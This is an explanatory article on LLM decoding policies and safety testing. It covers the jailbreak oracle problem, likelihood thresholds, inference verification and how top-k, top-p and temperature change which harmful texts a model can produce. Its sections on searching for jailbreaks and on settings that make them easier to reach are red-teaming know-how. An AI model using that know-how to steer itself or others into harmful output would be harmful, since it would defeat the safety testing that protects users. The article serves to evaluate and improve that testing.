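# Verifying LLM decoding: which sampled texts count as possible outputs, and what a tester can observe

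## How a model's text is drawn, and two questions about it

Verifying LLM decoding means checking claims about the texts a large language model (LLM) can produce, or about a text that someone says it produced. An LLM is a neural network that continues text. For each prompt, its weights (the numbers fixed by training) and a few settings define a probability distribution over possible answers, and each run draws one answer from it. Two people who send the same prompt can therefore get different answers, and a safety tester who sends it once sees only one of a very large number of possible answers.

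The same fact causes trouble for customers. Many buy access to a model that a company runs for them, and they see only the text that comes back. An unexpected answer is weak evidence that the company has substituted a cheaper model or changed a setting, because the correct model and settings can also produce unexpected answers.

### From scores to a text

An LLM works on tokens, units that may be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or a space. Its vocabulary is a fixed list of tokens, usually tens or hundreds of thousands. At each step the model takes in the prompt and the text so far and computes a score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. Logits can be negative and have no fixed sum. The softmax function turns them into next-token probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the total.

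In *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) work through a toy case of a customer-support agent with a vocabulary of four tokens, each standing for an action. The logits are 2.5 for looking up the order, 1.35 for escalating the case, 1.0 for asking a clarifying question and −1.0 for denying the request. Their exponentials are 12.182, 3.857, 2.718 and 0.368, which add up to 19.125. Dividing each by this sum gives probabilities of 0.637, 0.202, 0.142 and 0.019.

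Once the system has selected a token, it appends that token to the text and the model computes a new distribution for the next position. This repeats until the system selects the end-of-text token, a special vocabulary entry that stops generation. Aboulalaâ (2026) notes in *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* that the probabilities of all finite texts add up to one only if generation is certain to stop eventually. Otherwise, some of the probability belongs to texts that never end.

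The probability of a whole text, its sequence probability, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt *p* and the tokens before it:

P(t₁, …, tₙ | p) = P(t₁ | p) × P(t₂ | p, t₁) × … × P(tₙ | p, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

For a finished text, the last factor is the probability of the end-of-text token.

### Decoding policies and the seed

The decoding policy is the rule for choosing a token from the model's distribution. When the policy involves chance, it first computes the distribution to draw from, then draws a token from it. Aboulalaâ remarks that most accounts don't mention the draw. The distinction matters for verification because the settings determine which tokens remain possible, and the draw selects one of them.

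Greedy decoding skips the draw and always takes the most probable token. It gives the same text whenever the weights, the prompt and the arithmetic are the same, but it does not always find the most probable text. Suppose one first token has probability 0.6 and two possible continuations with probability 0.5 each, while another has probability 0.4 and a continuation with probability 0.9. Greedy decoding takes the first token and produces a text with probability 0.3, although the second token leads to a text with probability 0.36.

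Temperature, written T, divides every logit by T before the softmax. A low temperature concentrates probability on the leading token and a high one spreads it out, as Hydari and Iqbal's example shows:

| Action | T = 0.5 | T = 1.0 | T = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| look up the order | 0.869 | 0.637 | 0.453 |
| escalate the case | 0.087 | 0.202 | 0.255 |
| ask a clarifying question | 0.043 | 0.142 | 0.214 |
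| deny the request | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.079 |

A temperature of exactly zero would mean dividing by zero, so software usually treats that setting as greedy or near-greedy decoding. No temperature above zero reduces any token's probability to zero, so the model can still sample from a long tail of implausible tokens. Aboulalaâ calculates that if this tail holds 3% of the probability at each step, a 500-token answer will almost certainly include at least one token from it, and every later token will depend on that one.

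Top-k and top-p sampling remove the least probable tokens. Top-k keeps the k most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of the rest to zero and rescales the remaining probabilities to add up to one. With k = 2 at temperature 1, the support agent can only look up the order (now 0.76) or escalate (0.24). Top-p (nucleus sampling) keeps the smallest set of most probable tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. With p = 0.9, it keeps three tokens, because the top two reach only 0.839. Top-p therefore keeps few tokens at steps where the model's distribution has a sharp peak and many where it is flat.

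Systems often combine these settings, and the order in which they are applied can change which tokens are possible. Aboulalaâ gives the conventional order as temperature, then top-k, then top-p. The sampling algorithm in *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) filters by top-k and top-p first and applies temperature afterwards. For the support agent with T = 0.5 and p = 0.9, applying temperature first leaves two possible tokens, while filtering first leaves three. A provider that states its temperature and top-p but not their order has therefore not fully specified its decoding policy.

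Users sometimes control none of these sampling settings. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) gives the top-p threshold for its Claude models as typically 0.99 or 0.999. According to OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many companies' models, temperature, top-p and top-k values sent by the caller have no effect on the later Claude Opus 4.7, so the provider alone sets the policy.

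The permitted set is all the texts that have non-zero probability for a given model, prompt and decoding policy. Under greedy decoding, it contains one text.

The draw uses a pseudo-random number generator, a deterministic algorithm whose output looks random. A number called the seed determines that output. In the simplest procedure, the computer lays the probabilities end to end along the interval from 0 to 1, takes a number from the generator and selects the token whose stretch contains it. If the number is 0.70, the support agent escalates, because 0.70 lies between 0.637 and 0.839. Karvonen and colleagues report that most modern serving software instead uses the Gumbel-max trick, which adds seeded random noise to the logits, scaled by the temperature, and selects the token with the largest sum. Each token has the same probability under both procedures, but the same seed can lead them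 to different tokens. The weights, prompt, policy, drawing procedure and seed together determine the text, apart from the effects of numerical noise, the small differences that rounding and the order of operations cause between runs.

### A small token tree

Real permitted sets are too large to write down, so this example uses an invented one. Suppose that a user sends a forbidden request and that the model answers in two steps. The first token is R (the start of a refusal), S (the start of "Sure") or W (the start of "Well"). The second step stands for the rest of the answer, including the end-of-text token, and makes the text either safe or harmful. The sampler uses temperature 1 and no truncation.

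| Text | First step | Second step | Sequence probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| R, then safe | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.9016 |
| R, then harmful | 0.92 | 0.02 | 0.0184 |
| S, then harmful | 0.05 | 0.70 | 0.035 |
| S, then safe | 0.05 | 0.30 | 0.015 |
| W, then safe | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.024 |
| W, then harmful | 0.03 | 0.20 | 0.006 |

A text's opening token is only evidence of how the text will continue. The text in the second row opens as a refusal but then supplies the forbidden material, while the one in the fourth row opens with "Sure" and says nothing dangerous.

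### Does the permitted set contain a harmful text?

For the token tree, the table shows that the answer is yes. For a real model, the question is hard to answer. *Toward Principled LLM Safety Testing* (Lin, Suri and colleagues, 2025) formalizes it as the jailbreak oracle problem, where a jailbreak is a way of getting a model to produce what its safety training should prevent. The problem is to determine, for a given model, prompt and decoding policy, whether any harmful response has a sequence probability at or above a likelihood threshold, which excludes texts too improbable to count.

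Greedy decoding gives only one output per prompt, so one run is enough to check it. Under top-k sampling with k = 10, a 20-token answer has up to 10²⁰ versions, too many to check. Lin and colleagues object that most jailbreak evaluations use only greedy decoding, even though deployed systems sample. On the token tree, such an evaluation would test only the safe refusal and miss the other five texts.

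### Was this text produced as declared?

Inference verification starts with a text the tester already has and checks whether it came from the declared model, settings and seed. Karvonen and colleagues describe a provider, who runs the model, and a verifier, who has a trusted copy of it. The provider commits to a specification that covers the model's architecture and weights, numerical precision, temperature, top-p, top-k and seed. The verifier then tests whether the difference between the provider's text and its own recomputation is small enough for numerical noise to explain.

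Whether the provider returned the right text does not depend on whether the text is harmful. Suppose that on the token tree the declared seed leads to R and then to the safe ending, but the provider returns "Sure" with the safe ending. That text is harmless and belongs to the permitted set, but it is wrong because the declared seed leads to a different text.

A harmful text can be a correct sample. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) sent 876 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to four small open models of 7 to 12 billion parameters. Each model answered each request 20 times, using five seeds at each of four temperatures, and another LLM labelled the answers as refusal, partial compliance or compliance. Depending on the model, 18–28% of the requests received more than one label. One request for harmful instructions drew 3 refusals, 9 partly compliant answers and 8 compliant ones.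 Nothing in the set-up suggests that those 8 runs malfunctioned. They used the intended weights and settings, so a verifier would have had no reason to reject them.

Sampling doesn't account for every changed label in Larsen's data, though. At temperature 1.0, with only the seed varying, 12.6–23.6% of requests changed label. At temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference, 4.9–12.0% still did, which Larsen attributes to numerical noise and inconsistent labelling.

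Anthropic documented the opposite case, in which the text was harmless but wrong. On 25 August 2025 it deployed a faulty configuration to some of its servers, which occasionally gave high probability to tokens that should almost never have appeared. Some users who asked a question in English found a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer. The fault affected two of its Opus models until 28 August and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. A test for harmful content would have passed the greeting, but the model's weights, run correctly, would hardly ever have produced it there. Anthropic's routine checks included safety evaluations, and it acknowledges that its evaluations missed the degradation users were reporting.

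### Judge and oracle

A search for harmful texts needs a judge, which is a function that takes a prompt and a text and labels the text harmful or not harmful. Lin and colleagues write it as J(p, r), which equals 1 for a jailbreak and 0 otherwise. The "safe" and "harmful" labels in the table for the token tree come from the judge.

An oracle takes the model, the decoding policy, the prompt, the judge and the threshold, and checks whether the permitted set contains a harmful text above that threshold. It returns Sat and the text if it finds one, Unsat if its search ends without finding one, and Timeout if time runs out first. The oracle calls the judge, often many times, but the judge does not search for texts itself.

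"Oracle" also has an older meaning in software testing, so readers may see both senses in different papers. *LLM-Based Test Oracles* (Mughal and Bilal, 2026) explains that a test oracle is the part of a test that decides whether an output is correct. If a leap-year function returns "false" for 1900, the test oracle should accept that output, because 1900 was not a leap year. In that field, "the oracle problem" is the difficulty of finding a reliable way to make such decisions, which is unrelated to searching a permitted set.

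Work on LLM safety follows the older usage. The "test oracle" in *ASTRAL* (2025), an automated safety-testing tool, is an LLM that labels one output as safe, unsafe or unknown. *ASEval* (2026), on security tests for AI agents, has an "oracle" that inspects the record of an agent's actions, and denotes it by J, the letter that Lin and colleagues use for the judge. In *PurpCode* (2025), on training safer coding assistants, "oracles" and "verifiers" are two names for the components that evaluate a response, whereas in inference verification the verifier is the party that checks a provider. The input usually shows which sense an author means, since an oracle or verifier that must be given a finished text is a judge.

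## How probable a text must be to count

Lin and colleagues posed the jailbreak oracle problem in June 2025 and published a revised paper in 2026 at MLSys, a conference on machine-learning systems. Without truncation, sampling at any temperature above zero gives every finite text a nonzero probability. The permitted set then contains a harmful text for any model and any prompt, so an oracle without a likelihood threshold would always return Sat. The meaning of a Sat or Unsat result depends heavily on how the threshold is set.

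### The formal problem

An instance of the jailbreak oracle problem is a tuple ⟨M, D, p, J, τ⟩. M is the model, D the decoding policy, p the prompt, J the judge and τ the likelihood threshold, which is a function of the text's length. The problem is to determine whether there is a response r for which

P(r | M, p, D) ≥ τ(|r|) and J(p, r) = 1,

where |r| is the number of tokens in r. Anyone who has the model, the policy and the judge can confirm a Sat answer by recomputing the probability of the returned text and running the judge on it. An Unsat answer should come with evidence that the oracle has explored the possible responses sufficiently.

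The condition uses the probability after temperature and truncation. For the support agent, top-k with k = 2 raised the probability of looking up the order from 0.637 to 0.76. So a text can count under one policy but not another, even when both permit it.

The condition does not account for degrees of harm, so a mildly harmful text at the probability threshold counts while a far more dangerous one just below it does not.

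### A threshold that moves with length

A sequence probability is a product of numbers no greater than one, so it never rises as a text grows. If every token of an answer has probability 0.9, the product is 0.35 after 10 tokens, 0.000027 after 100 and about 10⁻²³ after 500. With a fixed threshold of one in a million, no such answer longer than 131 tokens would count, however harmful it was. Lowering the threshold to 10⁻²³ would admit the 500-token answer, but also ten-token texts in which every token had a probability of only 1%. Lin and colleagues reject fixed thresholds because, depending on the value chosen, they either confine the search to unrealistically short texts or are too permissive to support a meaningful guarantee.

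They instead compare a text with other texts of the same length. Their baseline is the n-token response likelihood, Lₙ, the expected probability of the first n tokens of an answer:

Lₙ = E[P(r₁, …, rₙ | M, p, D)]

The average runs over the answers that the model gives to the prompt under the policy and that have at least n tokens. The user chooses a number ε, and the threshold for a text of n tokens is

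τ(n) = ε × Lₙ.

With ε = 1, a text must be at least as probable as the average to count, but it can be up to 10,000 times less probable than average if ε = 10⁻⁴. Any text that counts at one value of ε also counts at every smaller value.

The revised paper uses a fixed threshold as well as relative ones. Lin and colleagues say that a developer could establish a safety bound before deployment, for example by proving that no jailbreak exists above probability 10⁻⁶ for a given set of prompts. But a long answer can fall below this threshold because of its length and still be unsafe. If each token has probability 0.9, every answer of 132 tokens or more has a probability below 10⁻⁶.

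### What the average measures

None of the following algebra comes from Lin and colleagues, though it needs nothing beyond their definition. Leave aside for a moment the condition that an answer must have at least n tokens. A run produces a given n-token text x with probability P(x), and the quantity to average is P(x) again. Each text therefore enters the average with its probability squared:

Lₙ = Σ P(x)²

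This sum is also the probability that two independent runs produce the same n tokens. Because the probabilities are squared, a text ten times as probable as another contributes a hundred times as much to the sum.

The baseline gives the desired result at two extremes. Under greedy decoding, Lₙ is 1 and the only permitted text counts at any ε up to 1. If a policy makes all its permitted texts equally probable, Lₙ equals their common probability and they all count. Problems arise between these extremes, when some texts are much more probable than others.

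The token tree is such a case. Its safe refusal has probability 0.9016, whose square is 0.8129. The squares of the other five texts add 0.0024, so L₂ ≈ 0.815. At ε = 0.05 the threshold is 0.041. The most probable harmful text ("Sure" with the harmful ending) has probability 0.035, so no harmful text counts and a correct oracle returns Unsat. At ε = 0.01 the threshold drops to 0.008, so that text counts, as does the refusal that turns harmful, which has probability 0.0184. The harmful text that opens with "Well" has probability 0.006 and still does not count.

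Because the refusal contributes most of L₂, a change among the safe texts alone can alter the oracle's answer. At ε = 0.04 the threshold is 0.0326 and the harmful "Sure" text counts. Suppose further safety training moves all the probability of the other two safe texts to the safe refusal, which rises to 0.9406, and leaves the probability of every harmful text unchanged. L₂ rises to 0.886 and the threshold to 0.0355, so the answer changes from Sat to Unsat even though a user is just as likely as before to receive a harmful answer. Lin and colleagues propose using an oracle to assess a model before and after a defence while keeping the prompts, the policy and τ fixed. Keeping τ fixed avoids this error, but keeping ε fixed does not, because the defence can change Lₙ.

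To restore the condition on length, we divide the sum by the probability that an answer reaches n tokens. This changes nothing on the token tree, where every text has two tokens, but it can matter a lot for real models. For example, if a model's standard refusal ends after 50 tokens, it contributes nothing to L₂₀₀, so the baseline for a 200-token text comes only from answers that reach 200 tokens.

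### Ordinary samples of 200 steps

The effect of squaring grows with length. If a policy makes 200 independent choices, each between a likely token with probability 0.9 and an unlikely one with probability 0.1, the squares at each step add up to 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. Since the steps are independent, L₂₀₀ is 0.82²⁰⁰, which is about e^(−39.7) or 5.8 × 10⁻¹⁸. A typical run picks the unlikely token 20 times, so its text has probability 0.9¹⁸⁰ × 0.1²⁰, about e^(−65) or 5.8 × 10⁻²⁹. That is roughly 10⁻¹¹ of L₂₀₀, the supposed average. Taken literally, ε = 10⁻⁴, the default in Lin and colleagues' experiments of June 2025, would exclude this ordinary sample.

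It would exclude nearly all of them, as the binomial distribution shows:

| ε | Unlikely tokens that a text may contain | Share of runs whose text counts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | at most 8 | 0.14% |
| 10⁻⁴ | at most 12 | 3.2% |
| 10⁻⁸ | at most 16 | 21% |
| 10⁻¹¹ | at most 20 | 56% |

L₂₀₀ is so high because of very rare runs. More than three-quarters of its value comes from texts with at most three unlikely tokens, and the policy produces such a text about once in 700,000 runs.

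Each additional step multiplies Lₙ by 0.82 but multiplies the probability of a typical text by only about 0.72. By the 73rd step, the probability of a typical text is less than 1/10,000 of Lₙ. A similar gap grows whenever the probabilities at a step are unequal, because their ordinary average is then larger than their geometric mean (the number whose logarithm is the average of their logarithms), and the probability of a typical long text follows the geometric mean. So a fixed ε, which was meant to treat short and long texts equally, becomes stricter for ordinary samples as they get longer.

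In a real model the steps are not independent, because each token changes the distribution for the next. Mudireddy, Bell and Mudumbai (2024), in *Slaves to the Law of Large Numbers*, prove that long texts still keep close to a typical probability. At each step they calculate the entropy of the distribution, which is the expected value of minus the logarithm of the drawn token's probability. For a long text drawn from the model, minus the logarithm of the text's probability, divided by the number of tokens, is almost always close to the average of these entropies. The proof requires a lower limit, such as 10⁻¹⁰, on the probability of any token that the policy can draw. They checked the result on texts sampled from GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B with top-k, k = 100. In every case they plotted, the two values differed by no more than two standard deviations, calculated from the token distributions.

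Much more probable texts exist. Mudireddy and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 8B had memorized an excerpt from *Alice in Wonderland* so well that it gave each next token a probability of about 99% on average. Even so, they estimate that a random run would depart from the excerpt after about 100 tokens. Such texts raise Lₙ far more than they affect what users see. The experiments concern the probability of single texts and do not include an estimate of Lₙ, so they support the calculation for a typical sample but do not show how large the gap is in a real model.

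The gap may well be smaller than in the example. For Llama 3.1, Lin and colleagues used temperature 0.6 and top-p with p = 0.9. Under these settings, a step offers no choice if the most likely token has a probability of 0.9 or more. Such a step lowers neither Lₙ nor the probability of the text, so the number of steps that offer a choice matters more than the number of tokens. If only 40 of 200 steps offered a choice between probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, a typical text would have about 0.6% of the average probability and would easily count at ε = 10⁻⁴.

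### How the experiments set the baseline

The sum that defines Lₙ has a term for every possible text, so nobody can calculate it exactly for a real model. Lin and colleagues estimate it by sampling the model's answers to random benign prompts from JailbreakBench, a public jailbreak benchmark, and measuring the generation probability at each token position. These measurements give a threshold for every length.

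This procedure departs from the definition, in which Lₙ is specific to the prompt under test. Conveniently, the same threshold then applies to every harmful prompt, so a very confident refusal to one prompt does not raise the threshold for that prompt alone. The estimate is probably also lower than the literal value. Lin and colleagues observe that models refuse in a rather narrow vocabulary, and if their answers to benign prompts are more varied, two runs will agree less often. On the token tree, a baseline of 0.1 from benign prompts would lower the threshold to 0.005 when ε = 0.05. All three harmful texts would then count, whereas none do under the literal definition.

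The procedure's description leaves open whether the average is over probabilities or their logarithms. In the 200-step example, averaging logarithms would set the baseline at the probability of a typical text, and about 86% of runs would count at ε = 10⁻⁴ instead of 3.2%. Averaging probabilities would be correct in principle, but a small sample would almost never include the rare texts that dominate Lₙ. An estimate from 100 runs would usually be more than a thousand times too low, and about a fifth of runs would then count at ε = 10⁻⁴. With either average, the threshold in the experiments was probably more lenient than the definition implies. The difference depends on the averaging rule, the benign prompts and the number of samples, so a reader cannot work out from ε alone which texts the experiments excluded.

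The procedure is stricter than the definition in one respect, because the pseudocode from June 2025 also applies τ to unfinished texts and discards any that fall below it. For example, a harmful answer might open with a token of probability 10⁻⁵ and continue with tokens of probability 0.95. With the baseline from the 200-step example and ε = 10⁻⁴, the whole text would easily be probable enough to count, but the search would discard it after the first token, whose probability alone is too low.

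### ε is not a frequency

Lin and colleagues explain ε = 10⁻⁴ by saying that the jailbreaks they discover "could appear once in every 10,000 generations". They also say that ε sets how likely a jailbreak must be compared with the average response, and their formal definition supports this second reading. A text at the threshold has probability ε × Lₙ, which equals ε only if the policy always gives the same answer, making Lₙ equal to 1. In the 200-step example, a text at the threshold would appear once in about 1.7 × 10²¹ runs.

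A tester cannot learn how often the model gives harmful answers from the probability of one text, even if that probability is correct. The frequency depends on the harmful-output probability, which is the sum of the probabilities of all harmful texts, but the oracle compares each text with the threshold separately. Answers that differ only by a comma count as separate texts, so a harmful answer with a million possible wordings may have a high total probability even though each wording is very improbable.

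The token tree shows the gap between the two quantities. Its three harmful texts have a total probability of 0.0594, so about one run in 17 is harmful. On the same explanation, ε = 0.05 would mean one generation in 20, yet the correct answer at that threshold is still Unsat. With 200 steps, the gap can be extreme. If the judge labelled every text with more than 12 unlikely tokens as harmful, 97% of runs would produce harmful text, but a faultless oracle would still return Unsat at ε = 10⁻⁴.

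A Sat answer gives a lower bound on the frequency of harmful answers, because they must be at least as common as the one text that the oracle returns. For long texts that bound is usually tiny. Measuring the frequency itself requires adding up the probabilities of harmful texts. *Refusal Is Not Robustness* (Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues, 2026) does this on a tree, pruning it token by token and setting no threshold for single texts.

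### The measured effect of ε

In the revised paper, Lin and colleagues varied the threshold ε for Llama 3.1 8B and found jailbreaks for 12.50% of prompts at ε = 1, 24.22% at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 31.25% at ε = 10⁻⁸. The first 10,000-fold reduction in ε nearly doubled the share, and the second added seven percentage points.

The June 2025 version reported a weaker effect. The team took 30 prompts each from JailbreakBench, AdvBench and AgentHarm, and allowed the search 25 minutes per prompt. The rate for Llama 3.1 8B was 41.1% at ε = 1 and 52.2% at ε = 10⁻⁴, and for the older Vicuna 7B it was 84.4% and 90.0%. The rates barely changed between ε = 0.1 and ε = 10⁻⁴. The two versions give very different rates for Llama 3.1 at ε = 10⁻⁴, so comparing ε values makes sense only within one version.

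The published rates are flat between 0.1 and 10⁻⁴, which suggests that the threshold ruled out few of the jailbreaks the search could reach. This would fit an estimate of Lₙ well below its literal value. It would equally fit a model whose wording becomes highly predictable once it begins to comply, giving its harmful answers high sequence probabilities. The rates alone are not enough to distinguish these explanations.

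The rates also mix the effect of the threshold with the effect of the time limit. With unlimited time, lowering ε could not reduce the share of prompts for which the search finds a qualifying harmful text. But a smaller ε leaves many more texts to search, so a search of fixed length covers a smaller part of them. Lin and colleagues tested this by also searching at larger values of ε and carrying over whatever they found, since it remains valid at smaller values. The final rate for Llama 3.1 rose by about ten percentage points. Each measured rate is therefore a lower limit on the true rate, and the underestimate is likely to be greatest at the smallest ε.

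The effect of ε also depends on the decoding policy. For Llama 3 8B under top-k with k = 5, lowering ε sharply raised the discovery rate. Top-k keeps five tokens at every step, even if some are very improbable, and many texts containing those improbable tokens can count only when ε is small.

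## How decoding settings change which texts are possible

A text belongs to the permitted set if the decoding policy allows each of its tokens at the point where it occurs. One disallowed token excludes the text and all its continuations. The same weights can therefore give a harmful text some probability under one policy and none under another.

### Which tokens a policy keeps

Li, Zenn and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees*, give a definition that covers all the truncation rules, although their aim is better answers in maths and coding, not safety testing. After each prefix x (the prompt and the text so far), the rule selects an active set A(x) of tokens. Let p(v | x) be the model's probability for token v, and Z(x) the total probability of the tokens in A(x). The policy then draws v with probability

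q(v | x) = p(v | x) / Z(x) if v is in A(x), and 0 otherwise.

The permitted set is then every text for which the product of these values is above zero. The policies differ in how they choose the active set:

| Policy | Active set |
|---|---|
| Greedy | the single most probable token |
| Temperature above zero, no truncation | the whole vocabulary |
| Top-k | the k most probable tokens |
| Top-p | the most probable tokens, in order, until their total reaches p |
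| Min-p | every token whose probability is at least a set fraction of the top token's |

Temperature replaces p(v | x) with a value proportional to p(v | x)^(1/T), which keeps the tokens in the same order of probability.

Renormalization divides each kept token's probability by Z(x), which redistributes the discarded tokens' probability among the kept tokens. If a rule discards 10% of the probability at each of 100 steps, every 100-token text that remains possible becomes about 38,000 times as probable. Top-p limits the increase to a factor of 1/p per step, because Z(x) is at least p. Top-k has no comparable limit. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) notes that top-k's scaling factor can vary wildly from step to step.

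### The token tree under different settings

Here is the token tree from the first section under seven policies, with the truncated ones at temperature 1:

| Policy | Permitted texts | Harmful-output probability |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 1 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| Top-p, p = 0.95 | 3 | 0.036 |
| Top-k, k = 2 | 4 | 0.055 |
| No truncation, T = 0.5 | 6 | 0.003 |
| No truncation, T = 1 | 6 | 0.059 |
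| No truncation, T = 2 | 6 | 0.231 |

With p = 0.9, R is the only first token left, because its probability of 0.92 already reaches p. The safe ending then has probability 0.98, so it is also the only option left. The safe refusal is therefore the only permitted text, and an oracle would correctly return Unsat at any threshold.

With p = 0.95, R's probability is below the threshold, so the policy also keeps S. Renormalization raises the probability of S from 0.05 to 0.05/0.97, or 0.0515. The safe ending is still the only one possible after R, but both endings are possible after S. The harmful "Sure" text has probability 0.0515 × 0.70 = 0.036, so about one run in 28 is harmful.

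Top-k with k = 2 keeps the same options at the first step, but it also keeps both endings after R. This makes the refusal that turns harmful possible again, with probability 0.9485 × 0.02 = 0.019, and brings the total to 0.055.

Truncation can also make harmful answers more frequent. If every answer that opened with "Well" were safe, the total probability of a harmful answer without truncation would be 0.0534. Top-k with k = 2 would discard only safe texts and so raise that probability to 0.055.

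Changing only the temperature leaves all six texts in the permitted set, but a harmful output is almost 80 times as likely at T = 2 as at T = 0.5, a difference that a membership test would not detect.

### The order of operations

Temperature affects which texts are possible when it is applied before top-p, as it did for the customer-support agent. On the token tree, suppose a provider declares T = 0.6 and p = 0.95. If its software applies temperature first, R's probability rises from 0.92 to 0.989. This exceeds p, so top-p excludes S, and the safe refusal is again the only permitted text. If the software truncates first, S remains, and about one run in 160 produces the harmful "Sure" text.

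Some programs apply temperature before truncation, and others apply it after. vLLM, open-source software for serving models, applies temperature, then min-p, then top-k and top-p. llama-server, a server program that people can run on their own machines, applies temperature last by default, according to the blog guide *Sampling args in llama-server*. With top-k alone, the order makes no difference because temperature doesn't change the ranking of tokens.

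Mistral AI's *Concept Deep Dive* warns that the order of top-k and top-p can matter too. For the customer-support agent at temperature 1, with k = 3 and p = 0.85, the two most probable actions have a total probability of 0.839. If top-p is applied first, it therefore keeps three actions, and top-k then removes none. If top-k is applied first and the software renormalizes, the same two actions total 0.855, so top-p discards the third.

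The decoding policy can include more than temperature and truncation. Before applying them, vLLM can restrict the vocabulary to a list of allowed tokens, exclude banned words, add a bias to chosen logits and penalize tokens that have already appeared. The lists remove tokens outright, while the biases and penalties can change how tokens rank and therefore which text greedy decoding produces.

A tester's own software can also change the set. Lin and colleagues save time by looking for top-p candidates only among the 512 most probable tokens, which they consider enough for typical values of p. Holtzman and colleagues report that a top-p set usually contains between one and a thousand tokens for GPT-2, a much older model. The shortcut could therefore miss permitted tokens where the distribution is very flat.

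### The experiment on Llama 3.1 8B

Lin and colleagues tested how much the decoding policy matters for a real model by running their oracle on Llama 3.1 8B with 128 harmful prompts and ten minutes of search per prompt. They tried top-p with p = 0.8 and 0.9, top-k with k = 5, 10 and 20, and temperatures of 0.6 and 1.0. Under the model's default settings (p = 0.9, T = 0.6), the search found a jailbreak for 31 prompts (24%). Under top-k, it found one for more than 90% of prompts at every value of k.

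The search succeeded much more often under top-k with k = 5 than under the default settings, even though it could cover only a far smaller share of the permitted texts in the same ten minutes. The default settings left an average of about 2.33 tokens to choose from at each step, so a 23-token answer, the average length of this model's refusals, has roughly 3 × 10⁸ versions, against 10¹⁶ with k = 5. Some of the gap in success may come from the likelihood threshold τ. If the team recalculated the baseline for each policy, as the definition requires, the more varied answers under top-k would have lowered it.

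Lin and colleagues also report that for 30 of the 128 prompts, the search found nothing under the default settings but succeeded under any alternative. Of the 97 prompts for which the default search found nothing, 89 ran out of time and 8 ended in Unsat. Unless the 30 prompts come from a separate set of runs, at least 22 of them were Timeouts, which do not show that no solution exists under the default settings.

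At a given temperature, top-p with p = 0.8 keeps only tokens that p = 0.9 also keeps, so any harmful text permitted at p = 0.8 is also permitted at p = 0.9. If the alternatives included p = 0.8 at the default temperature, the default settings permitted harmful texts for all 30 prompts. In that case, the default search must have failed to reach them in time or excluded them as too improbable.

### Fitted training or nearly impossible tokens?

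Lin and colleagues see the 30 prompts as support for Huang and colleagues' 2023 hypothesis that safety training overfits to a model's default decoding settings. They think developers probably train a model on answers drawn under those settings and then test it under the same ones, so they don't see how it behaves under other settings at either step. But Lin and colleagues give no evidence about the settings used in training, and Huang and colleagues relied on differences in overall success rates.

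The top-k result may have a simpler explanation, part of which Lin and colleagues give. When a model is about to refuse, top-p may leave little besides the refusal, but top-k still keeps k tokens. *Hierarchical Neural Story Generation* (2018) used top-k with k = 10 to reduce the risk of very unlikely words. Top-k does reduce this risk compared with unrestricted sampling, but Holtzman and colleagues point out that when the distribution has a sharp peak, a large k admits inappropriate candidates and renormalization makes them more probable. Suppose a refusal's first token has probability 0.9999. With k = 5, the four alternatives have a combined probability of at most 0.0001, but every text that begins with one of them and continues with permitted tokens is in the permitted set.

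Such tokens may be poor evidence of what the model has learned, because the softmax gives some probability even to a token that would never occur in that place. *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* (2022) therefore treats truncation as an attempt to recover the true distribution of the training text. *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) proves that discarding tokens below a probability threshold can guarantee that every token drawn has a nonzero true probability. Top-k offers no such guarantee because it selects tokens by rank and doesn't set a probability threshold.

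Top-k seems to matter much less in ordinary sampling, which measures how often harmful answers appear. *SafeChain* (2025) tested models that reason at length before answering. For one 7-billion-parameter model, the safety score fell from 30% to below 20% as temperature rose to 1.2, while changing p or k made no significant difference. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) also found that temperature had the largest effect and that top-p and top-k had milder effects. Both papers used other models and prompts, so the comparison is loose, but this pattern would be expected if top-k mostly adds harmful texts that a search can find but users rarely receive.

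*S-Eval* (2024) varied one setting at a time and also found that randomness reduced safety. But it used only prompts that the models had answered safely under greedy decoding, so the safety scores could not rise. The paper also suggests that top-k has a small effect partly because top-p, when applied after top-k, removes many of the tokens that a larger k would add.

A result from Lin and colleagues counts against dismissing the top-k jailbreaks as an artefact. They also tested a model that had undergone latent adversarial training, a defence that disturbs a model's internal activations during training so that it learns to behave safely despite the disturbance. The search found no jailbreaks under the default settings and, with k = 5, found them for only 3 of 128 prompts (2.34%). So improbable tokens need not lead to harmful answers, and training can affect what follows them.

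I think the improbable tokens are a more likely explanation than overfitting for the gap between top-k and top-p, because that explanation needs no assumption about how Llama was trained. Both explanations could be true. To separate them, someone would have to train copies of one model on answers drawn under different policies and test each copy under every policy.

### Whose policy should a test fix?

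When the provider of a hosted model fixes the decoding settings, the natural policy to test against is the one the provider actually uses, including the order of operations and any banned tokens. Whether the servers run the declared settings is a separate question. If the product uses greedy decoding, a greedy test is the right one because it matches the product apart from numerical noise. If the product samples, a greedy test is not enough. *Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) argues that deterministic runs systematically underestimate rare harmful outputs.

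The same model can have different default settings in different systems. Hugging Face's *Generation*, the documentation for the widely used Transformers library, explains that the library takes temperature, k and p from a configuration file supplied with the model. If the file gives no k, the library uses 50, and it decodes greedily unless someone turns sampling on. *Where can I locate the default parameter values for a specific model?*, from the hosting company Together AI, lists a temperature of 0.6 and a top-p of 0.9 from the file for Llama 3.3 70B. If the file omits k, Together AI passes on no value for it, whereas Transformers would add its limit of 50 tokens. A tester could therefore use the same file in both places and still test two different decoding policies.

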